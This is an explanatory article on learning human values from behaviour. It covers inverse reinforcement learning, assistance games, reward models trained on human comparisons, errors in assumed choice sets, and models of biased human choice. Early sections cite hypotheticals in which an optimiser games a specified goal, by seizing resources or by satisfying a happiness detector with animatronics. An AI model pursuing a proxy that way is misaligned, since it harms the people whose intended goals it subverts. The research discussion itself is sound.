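# Open problems in learning human values from behaviour

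## What value learning is and what it takes for granted

Value learning is the proposal that an artificial intelligence (AI) should infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, and then act on its conclusions. Its designers would specify a method for finding the goal rather than the goal itself. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The most developed technical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program observes an agent's actions and computes which goals would explain them. Supporters see value learning as a way around the difficulty of stating human values exactly. Critics reply that the inference depends on assumptions about people that cannot be learned from observation, and some think alignment researchers should work on other problems first.

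### Why infer values at all

The usual argument for learning goals is that hand-written ones fail in ways their designers did not foresee. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine whose task is to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Soares also discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then have a machine maximise the happiness it recognises. He points out that a world full of animatronic figures that set off the recogniser would score highest, an objection Hibbard later accepted. One could add rules that the emotions must come from real humans and that those humans must not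 be drugged, but each rule blocks only one way of raising the score, and the machine would still search for others.

Soares quotes a general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimises it will often push the other features to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those features.

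Soares suggests specifying values indirectly. Nobody can write out a formal criterion for a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to recognise cats from examples, and perhaps they could train one to recognise valuable outcomes too. He adds that recognising what people want would not be enough, since humans understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. A value learner therefore needs both a method for inferring values and a design that makes it act on them. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) had already defined "value learners" as agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, so long as their designers tell them what constitutes evidence about that function. Much of the later argument is about how hard it is to specify what counts as evidence.

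The technical work is older than these papers. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of IRL, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit him with seeing at once that it has no unique answer, even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then worked out the set of all reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. The set was large, so they used a heuristic to choose from it, preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

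Engineers have a more everyday reason to want such methods, which is that the reward for some tasks is hard to specify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is much less clear what numbers would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest real application they know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

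Copying what people do is of little use where circumstances differ, but an estimate of their preferences, if it is right, still applies. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post about wrong models in IRL, mention the difficulty of using drivers from the 1930s to improve a self-driving car, and most actions in books and videos are ones that software would never perform. Economists have long estimated preferences for the same reason. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records are a poor guide to how people would behave under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what they would do under others.

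### The parts of the model

Researchers usually set the problem up as a Markov decision process. In this model, S is the set of states (the ways the world can be) and A is the set of actions open to the agent. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s. A reward function R gives each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

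Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from samples of a policy, given as states paired with the actions taken there, whereas reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function.

Q_R(s, a) is the total discounted reward, according to R, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. It explains why people do things they do not enjoy. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 1, the kettle is one flight up, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Climbing the stairs earns a reward of zero, but its Q is 0.9 because the tea comes one step later. A learner that considered only immediate reward could not explain the climb.

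### From choices to a reward function

Suppose the learner has a record D of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. The Bayesian form of IRL is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to the reward function R before it sees any data. Each factor P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) is a likelihood, the probability that someone with reward function R would take action aᵢ in state sᵢ. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R given the record D. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities the learner divides each candidate's score by the sum of all the candidates' scores. The learner can multiply the factors together if each choice depends only on the current state and the person's policy stays the same throughout.

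The likelihood needs a rationality model, an assumed link from a person's reward function to their actions. The commonest is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q_R(s, a))

Here exp is the exponential function, and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the actions available in s gives a probability. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the same rule with a parameter λ equal to 1/β, so a smaller λ means a more reliable person.

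A small case shows the formulas at work. A person picks tea over coffee. The learner considers two hypotheses: under "prefers tea", tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and under "prefers coffee" the numbers are swapped. The priors are even, at 0.5 each, and β is 1. Nothing follows the choice, so Q is just the reward. If she prefers tea, the probability that she picks it is

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73

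If she prefers coffee, the probability that she picks tea is 0.27. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers tea, given that she picked tea, is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

Each choice of tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 0.73/0.27, which is e, about 2.72. From even odds, three such choices raise the odds to e³, about 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. If she then takes a coffee on the fourth day, the odds drop to e² and the probability to 0.88. The learner has no hypothesis on which she likes some variety, so it has to explain the four choices as either one lapse by a tea drinker or three lapses by a coffee drinker.

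These figures depend on β and the prior as much as on the person. With β = 2, a single cup of tea would have raised the probability to 0.88, and with β = 0.5, only to 0.62. If the learner had started with a probability of 0.1 for "prefers tea", three cups would have raised it to 0.69 instead of 0.95. Enough data will usually outweigh a poor prior, as long as the prior gives the truth some probability. But more data does not correct a wrong β or a wrong account of how she chooses in the same way, because the learner uses these to interpret every new observation.

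### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with having a robot learn a person's reward function by watching her and then adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that learned from her morning behaviour that she wants coffee would then want coffee itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective that the human gets what she wants. The second is that standard IRL assumes the person acts efficiently and alone, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may do better to teach it.

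Their answer was to make the human and the robot players on the same side of a game, now often called an assistance game. Formally it consists of

- a set of world states S, and separate sets of actions for the human and the robot, Aᴴ and Aᴿ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), so that the next state depends on what both of them do;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), so that each θ stands for one version of what the human wants;
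- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

At the start, the human observes θ and the robot does not. At each step, they both see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot therefore has a reason to find out about θ, and the human has a reason to help it, so nobody has to program in curiosity or teaching as separate aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief (its probability distribution over θ). This makes the game far easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general, though it can still be hard.

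One of their examples shows why teaching helps. A human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot running IRL would conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

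People seem to behave somewhat like this. Ho and colleagues had participants move across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some had only to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the researchers expected a difference, participants who were showing took a path that revealed the goal in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, against 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. A learner that assumes a person is just doing the task when they are showing it uses the wrong likelihood, but in these experiments standard IRL algorithms still learned better from people who were showing. This result is reassuring for small grids and cooperative teachers, but other mistakes about how people choose may have different effects. Researchers have also used a version of the assistance game, called the off-switch game, to study whether a robot would let a person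 switch it off.

### Reward models and stated choices

Companies that train language models rely on simpler evidence. They show a person two replies to the same request and ask which is better. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. An expert compares pairs of trajectories (records of states or actions), a program fits a reward model to the comparisons, and a policy then maximises the modelled reward.

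For a language model the trajectory is a reply. The reward model is a neural network that takes a request x and a reply y and returns a number r(x, y). In the standard version, the probability that the person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

This is the Boltzmann likelihood with two options, with β absorbed into the scale of r. If one reply scores 1 more than the other, the person should choose it 73 per cent of the time, as with the tea. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies with high scores.

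Learning rewards from human comparisons differs from the Bayesian calculation in two ways. It usually keeps one best-fitting reward function and discards the rest of the posterior, so the system has no direct record of how uncertain it should be. The evidence also consists of judgements about outputs, not choices whose consequences the rater has to live with. Comparisons are in one respect easier to interpret than everyday behaviour, because both options are on the screen and the click is clearly the choice. But someone still has to assume how a click relates to what the rater values. If raters favour a long, confident answer over a correct one, the learned reward will favour it too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note that rewards learned from feedback are generally not tied to any particular human value or ethical principle, which makes it hard to inspect what a system has learned.

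### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much such errors matter depends on how the learned values will be used. *Ambitious* value learning tries to capture what people care about so well that an AI far more capable than any human could optimise for it without limit and leave the world better by human standards. *Narrow* value learning tries to learn what someone wants in a given task. *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts on whether the approach is feasible, covers the two in separate parts.

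The route model in Google Maps is narrow. If it gives too little weight to scenery, some people have a duller drive, and they can ignore its advice. An ambitious learner that left out scenery, or anything else people care about, would run into the difficulty Russell described, because the optimiser could push the missing feature to an extreme. The tea and coffee inference could serve either purpose with the same mathematics, but a probability of 0.95 is plenty for deciding which drink to bring and may not be enough for deciding what all future kitchens should contain. Researchers disagree about which kind alignment needs, and people who think ambitious value learning is hopeless may be content with the narrow kind.

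### What the calculation takes as given

Before the learner could reach 0.73, someone had to divide the data into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable for an expert parking a car, where instruments can record the controls and a simulator can supply the transition function, but it is not reasonable for videos or history books, where the actions aren't marked. The learner also had to be given the choice set, the options a person had when she acted, because the Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over them. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for a more general method, criticises typical algorithms for both requirements.

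Value learning also assumes a rationality model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists three in common use: an agent that always takes a best action, an agent whose objective includes a bonus for acting randomly, and the Boltzmann agent. They handle error differently, but all three assume that the person more or less pursues her reward. The learner can't determine from the record which model to use, and an impossibility theorem suggests that behaviour alone could never be enough to determine it.

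The learner also needs a reward hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it treats as possible. In the example, this set had two members. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability within the set, so it cannot give any to a hypothesis outside it. If the person drinks tea only because her doctor told her to, the learner will still grow increasingly confident that she prefers tea.

The last assumption is that the learner observes the person's world from outside. This assumption is harder to see because no symbol stands for it. The states, actions and transitions describe only the person's world. The learner has unlimited time to calculate, and nothing that happens in that world can damage its records or change its program. Assistance games include the robot's actions in the model but not its reasoning. A real AI system would be a physical part of the world it reasons about, running on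 hardware that both it and people can alter.

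## What counts as an action, and which actions were possible

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a list of states and actions, but sensors record only physical events, such as light reaching a camera or pressure on a key. Before inference can begin, a person or a program has to decide which actions these events represent and what else the person being observed could have done at the time. The learning algorithm takes both decisions as given, so a mistake in either causes errors in its estimate of that person's values.

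### From a recording to a list of actions

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the first task with a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of what is happening, and the video often jumps forward in time. The actions can be slight, such as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot. A program has to find each movement, decide where it begins and ends, and match it to the situation the pilot was in.

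How a program divides behaviour into actions affects what the learner infers. In the tea example, each choice of tea multiplied the odds that the person prefers tea by 2.72. Suppose a program divides a video of her making one cup into reaching for the tin, taking out a bag and dropping it into the cup. If it labels each of these a choice of tea over coffee, the learner multiplies the odds by 2.72 three times and reaches a probability of 0.95 from a single cup. The last two movements probably carried out a decision she had already made, but the video doesn't show when she made it.

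The program also has to separate deliberate acts from other bodily movements. Steinhardt and Evans suppose that someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex. If the blow counts as an action, the learner has to find a reward function that explains it, and may infer that he likes hurting people. If it doesn't count, the learner should discard it. To decide which it is, philosophers and neuroscientists might investigate the mental processes that came before the blow. A program that sorts video into actions has to classify the blow one way or the other, and engineers who use an off-the-shelf program adopt its classification, however contentious. IRL cannot correct the classification later, because it doesn't observe the mental processes that connect the pilot's values to his movements.

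Better video models would help with the nods and nudges, where human viewers mostly agree on the right label. They would not settle the case of the blow, since a model trained on human labels would learn whatever the labellers believe about reflexes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise assistance games, describes a similar case in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He imagines a pattern of firing neurons that reliably predicts what he will do next. The pattern could be anticipation of ice cream, which would represent a goal, or the trigger for a tic that he dislikes and cannot stop. He thinks observation alone cannot separate the two without a normative assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake.

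Even a clearly deliberate act can be described in many ways, and each description suggests different alternatives. When a woman submits a job application online, she contracts a muscle in her finger, presses a key, sends the application and takes a step towards a new career. The computer records a keystroke, and one alternative to that is pressing the next key over. Comparing her act with staying in her current career is much more relevant to what she wants from life.

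The Boltzmann formula is also sensitive to how finely the designer divides the options. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and two for coffee, with milk and without, and the person cares only whether she gets tea or coffee. With β = 1 and the same rewards as before, a tea drinker presses the tea button with probability e / (e + 2) ≈ 0.58, and a coffee drinker with probability 1 / (1 + 2e) ≈ 0.16. One press of the tea button raises the probability that she prefers tea from 0.5 to 0.79. If the designer had treated the two coffee buttons as a single option, the same press would have raised it to 0.73.

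### Clicks and deliberate signals

Steinhardt and Evans point out that logs of computer use avoid part of this problem. A website can store exactly what was on the screen (the state) and each click or scroll (the action). The same is true of any task that people do on a computer, so nobody has to recognise physical gestures such as a nod.

Computer logs cover only some people and some behaviour. Many people have only a limited ability to use a computer, so their values would be missing, and preferences about physical activities are hard to learn from clicks. Even for people who are online all day, the logs have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia on most days, then takes the final exam, passes and gets an internship because of it. The logs would probably contain the reading but much less about what it was for. Most of the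 available data consists of short snapshots of many different people, so it would rarely cover one person's plan from start to finish. Logging also fixes the level of description by treating each click as an action, but the decision to study doesn't correspond to any single click.

Another way to avoid guessing is to have people act in order to inform the machine, as they do in assistance games. The interview with Hadfield-Menell doesn't cover how a robot would identify a person's actions in raw physical events, and the formal game lists them in advance. But one of his examples shows that a list is not always enough. A robot watches a person move through a maze and will later act in a similar one. She can solve the maze as well as she can, and the robot can infer what she wanted. If the practice maze doesn't matter to her, she can instead encode her reward function in her moves, using left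 and right as binary digits.

A code can convey far more information than ordinary behaviour, but it is brittle. Hadfield-Menell notes that there is no limit to how badly the robot can do if it decodes her moves wrongly, and that under many codes a small error could make it minimise what she wants maximised. When she is just solving the maze, her mistakes tend to be related to how bad they are for her, which gives some protection. So even with a perfect record of her steps, the robot would still have to know whether she was using a code or just solving the maze.

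### The options she had

Once the learner has identified an action, it also needs to know what else the person could have done. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if the learner wrongly assumes a person has some ability, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to use it.

In the tea example, suppose the coffee machine was broken on all three days. Tea was then the only drink available, so she would have taken it with probability 1 whatever she preferred. The three cups therefore carry no information about her preference, and the probability that she prefers tea should stay at 0.5. A learner that wrongly assumes coffee was available still reaches 0.95.

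This calculation assumes she had to drink something. Suppose she could also have had no drink, which is worth 0 to her. A tea drinker would then take the tea with probability 0.73, and a coffee drinker, who also values tea at 0, would take it with probability 0.5. After three cups of tea, the probability that she prefers tea rises to 0.76. The evidence is the same in all three versions, but the conclusion depends on whether the designer included coffee and counted doing nothing as an option.

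Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to handle such questions. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set, including feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Their model has two ingredients. The first is the set of options C. The second is a grounding function ψ, which maps each option c to something the robot could do. It is needed because the reward function r assigns values to the robot's behaviour, and a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. The Boltzmann rule, applied to the options in C, then gives the probability that the person picks c:

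P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

If an option could stand for several courses of behaviour, the learner uses their average reward.

When someone can switch a robot off, for instance, C contains pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing the button stands for what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, while doing nothing stands for letting the robot finish what it was about to do. A press is therefore evidence that the person prefers the robot to stop there, and the robot can learn to avoid what it was about to do in future. The method also explains why a robot should still move when someone tells it "Do not go into the water". Standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have chosen different words.

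This model treats doing nothing as a choice, so the robot can learn from it too. If nobody presses the button, the robot has some evidence that its plan is acceptable. This inference is reasonable if its owner is watching and can easily reach the button. If she has fallen asleep, doing nothing was her only option, so it isn't evidence that she approves of the plan.

People's past behaviour can be evidence in the same way. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. The robot can compare the carpet's state with other states people could have left it in, and infer that they avoided walking on it. Here too the designer has to supply the alternatives, and the inference fails if the carpet is so new that people have had little chance to walk on it.

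When a person demonstrates a task, the robot assumes that she rejected every other trajectory she could have performed. A demonstration can therefore rule out more reward functions than an on-screen comparison, but nobody observes the set of alternatives, and the designer may get it wrong. This risk doesn't arise with on-screen comparisons. Jeon and colleagues recognise it, and add that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

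They also suggest learning from which kind of feedback someone gives, which they call a meta-choice. A person who turned the robot off has also decided not to correct its movement or explain what was wrong, so the robot was presumably doing something that called for a shutdown. The robot could learn more from the same behaviour this way, but the designer would have to specify another choice set. An owner who doesn't know that the robot understands speech, for example, hasn't decided against speaking to it.

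### When the assumed options are wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) used the same model to test how much such errors harm inference. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The choice set therefore has to reflect what she noticed as well as what she could reach. Hadfield-Menell similarly says in the interview that people are limited in how many options, and even what types of options, they can consider.

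Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares. The reward depended on how much lava a path crossed, whether it reached a goal square and how many steps it took. They built choice sets at random from all the paths that would be best under some reward function. A simulated person picked the best path in her own set, and a robot inferred her reward function from that path while assuming she had chosen from a different set.

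They then compared this robot with one that knew the person's real choice set. They measured regret as the value lost relative to the better-informed robot, rather than relative to the best possible policy, as is usual. Regret in this sense can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes helps.

They sorted the errors by how the options the robot thought were available to the person differed from her actual options, and by whether the best option across both sets was one she had.

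| Was the best option open to her? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she did not have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

They left out cases in which the person picks an option that the robot had treated as impossible. In those cases, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

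The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. When the best option had been open to the person, the average regret was also close to zero. Freedman and colleagues proved that it is exactly zero under certain conditions. Suppose the person would pick the same path from either of two choice sets, X and Y. If she has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the value the robot would have achieved by assuming X, minus the value it achieves by assuming Y. If she has Y and the robot assumes X, the regret is the same difference with its sign reversed. When the two situations are equally likely, the regrets average to zero.

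The proof is less reassuring than it sounds because it averages over errors in both directions, which can cancel out. A robot that regularly makes the same error, assuming people knew about options they never noticed, gets no benefit from this. In the broken coffee machine example, the learner's 0.95 confidence that the person prefers tea is unjustified either way, but it is harmful only if she actually prefers coffee.

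The results were by far the worst when the robot's set of options included some the person lacked and omitted some she had, and the best option was not open to her. The highest regret in that case was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the robot only added options. In one example, the person had two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. Apart from her path, the robot's set contained only shorter paths with less lava. The robot inferred that she wanted to cross lava and take as long as possible, the opposite of what she wanted. The robot cannot get her preferences backwards like this if its set includes every option she considered and at least two of those differed in value, because the set then contains a worse option that she turned down.

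Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a large assumed set. This protects against the extreme case, but one of their experiments shows that adding options can still lead to high regret. They modelled a person who considers only paths that end at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot's set contained one more path, which avoided the lava altogether and never reached the goal. That addition produced a regret of 0.666, well above the average for the random sets in which the robot only added options. A larger set also makes the person less likely to do something the robot had considered impossible, so the robot's mistakes become harder to detect.

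It is hard to know how far these figures apply to people. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, and they plan to test more complex environments. In their grids, adding options tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been, whereas in the tea example, adding coffee made the learner more confident. The explanation of how an inference can reverse the truth is probably more useful than the averages.

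### Finding an agent in a physical system

The discussion so far assumes that someone has already picked out the person. The cockpit video may also show switches, clouds and a control column that moves under autopilot, and a program that began with physics alone would have to work out which of these act. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a test for part of this problem. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from the laws of physics and what it is made of (the physical stance) and predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).

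Physics explains a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, since the desire would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play well just by reacting to the position. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

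Orseau and colleagues turn this into a Bayesian comparison. A device is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to the next output. An agent has a goal and a model of its environment, and usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. The observer calculates how probable the observed outputs are on average across all the devices she considers, M_d, and across all the agents, M_g. If she starts with even odds,

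P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Calculating M_g is a form of Bayesian IRL, except that it adds up the contributions of all the goals and doesn't need to single one out.

Orseau and colleagues set up the test in a grid where a triangle moves among four coloured balloons, each of which could be its goal. A device in this grid reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. Suppose the triangle is already moving along an empty corridor and continues six squares straight towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. Under their formulas, an agent is then about three times as probable as a device. But a ball rolling down the corridor would leave the same record, and an observer who had given more weight to rolling balls would get a different answer. Orseau and colleagues accept this and treat the result as a subjective probability that depends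 on what the observer knows and how well she can apply each stance.

The test can't pick out the pilot's actions on its own, because it assumes "a clearly identified system" with inputs and outputs at discrete time steps. Someone would first have to draw a boundary around the pilot, list his possible outputs and divide the time into steps, which is most of the work of identifying his actions in the video. One could try many boundaries and keep the systems that look most like agents. The pilot might pass, but so might the two pilots together, or the airline, and the test gives no reason to learn the pilot's values rather than the airline's.

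The comparison between agents and devices also relies on a rationality model. Its agents usually take a best action, so a person who keeps making the same mistake may look more like a device. Orseau and colleagues do allow that a system can still count as an agent if it switches goals only rarely.

The pilot's blow would probably be as borderline a case as the thermostat, since "if struck, strike back" and "he wants to protect himself" are both short descriptions. Even a clear result would not show that he hit back deliberately. The comparison depends on how well each description predicts the behaviour, so a description in terms of goals still suits AlphaGo's network, which only reacts. The comparison therefore doesn't answer Steinhardt and Evans's question, which was what went on in the pilot's head before he struck.

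## How models of human rationality go wrong

A learner can misjudge a person's values if its model of rationality is wrong, even if it has a correct record of what she did and what else she could have done. Boltzmann rationality treats every departure from her best option as a random error. People do make random errors, but they also make systematic ones when they put things off, act on false beliefs or follow habits they regret.

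### Random and systematic error

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and chooses between them according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Over 100 days she takes tea about 73 times and coffee about 27 times. For a learner that uses the same formula, each coffee cancels out one tea, which leaves 46 teas and odds of about e⁴⁶ to 1 that she prefers tea. The 27 coffees slow the learner down but don't lead it to the wrong answer. Now suppose she still prefers tea, but the coffee machine is next to her desk and she takes coffee on 73 of the 100 days, out of a habit she would like to break. The learner now gives the same odds that she prefers coffee, and another 100 days of this behaviour would raise them. Estimating β as well would not help, because a preference for coffee with β = 1 fits her record very well.

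The same thing can happen when companies train language models on human comparisons. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated raters who sometimes preferred the biased answer. Before training on these ratings, the model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time. After standard training, it did so 47.9 per cent of the time if the raters had been evenly split, but less than 2 per cent of the time if they had preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

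Lowering β for all the comparisons did not help. If three quarters of raters prefer the biased answer, the learner looks for a reward gap that makes this choice 75 per cent likely, which is ln 3 / β, or about 1.1/β. A smaller β makes the gap wider, but the biased answer still comes out ahead. Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own β. A second language model estimated the probability D that the chosen answer reflected a bias, and the learner used

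β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose much of its weight and k sets how sharply it does so. This raised the share of sound answers to 67.6 per cent. It worked only where the second model could recognise the bias, and for four kinds of bias where that model was close to guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point. The raters were also simulated, and every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. Questions about what people value don't come with one.

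Knowing which way people tend to err can help in inferring what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, describe a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that treats human error as random noise gives no basis for favouring either explanation. Someone who knows that people usually underestimate how long tasks take (the planning fallacy) would favour the first.

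Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much knowing how a person is irrational matters. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the expected reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows. They altered one part of the equation at a time to model different kinds of irrationality. For example, exaggerating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist, and discounting the future more heavily produces someone short-sighted. They simulated people of each kind in small random worlds and had a learner infer which of 64 reward functions each person had.

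In simulations, a learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but only roughly the right strength did better than one that assumed noise. A learner that knew the bias exactly could often infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, for example, a far-sighted driver merged in the same way whatever speed she preferred, but a short-sighted driver who liked speed revealed her preference by starting to overtake on the right. The harm in these simulations came mostly from the learner's mistaken model, and much less from the bias itself.

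### Putting things off

One well-studied bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward or cost d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full size, where k (unrelated to the k above) measures impatience. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The standard discount factor γ never produces such a reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay.

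Steinhardt and Evans simulated what inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would infer about a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She gets a reward of -1 for working and 0 for relaxing. Completing the task earns her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay, and IRL has to infer R. A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on day 1 or not at all, but the simulated Alice waits until day 9.

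She can care about the paper and still do this. Say that k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 ≈ 0.33. She puts it off, and the next day the same calculation gives the same answer. On day 9 she can't put it off any longer, so she works, since 0.25 is more than the zero she would get from not working.

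Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's record to two learners. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. The other learner allowed for the possibility that she discounted hyperbolically, and it never became confident that she didn't care. An assistant that relied on the noise model on day 6 would have had good reason to help her drop the paper.

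When Alice finally did the work, the noise model's estimate of R returned close to its prior, despite nine days of observations. A rational person would have worked at once or never, so the model could fit her behaviour only by treating her as extremely erratic, and an erratic person's choices are weak evidence of what she wants. With a longer deadline, the gap between the two learners would have been bigger.

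*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that jointly infers a person's utilities, beliefs and discount rate, how noisy her choices are, and whether she foresees her own impatience. A *naive* planner assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner knows that she will be tempted. In the paper's example, a naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If the learner infers that the first walker was naive, it can also infer that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them as she passed the shop.

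To see whether these inferences were plausible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, participants knew nothing about her tastes and wrote their own explanations. The three most likely explanations were the same for the model and the participants, although both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and take the long route to the cafe once. Of these people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. A model without time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

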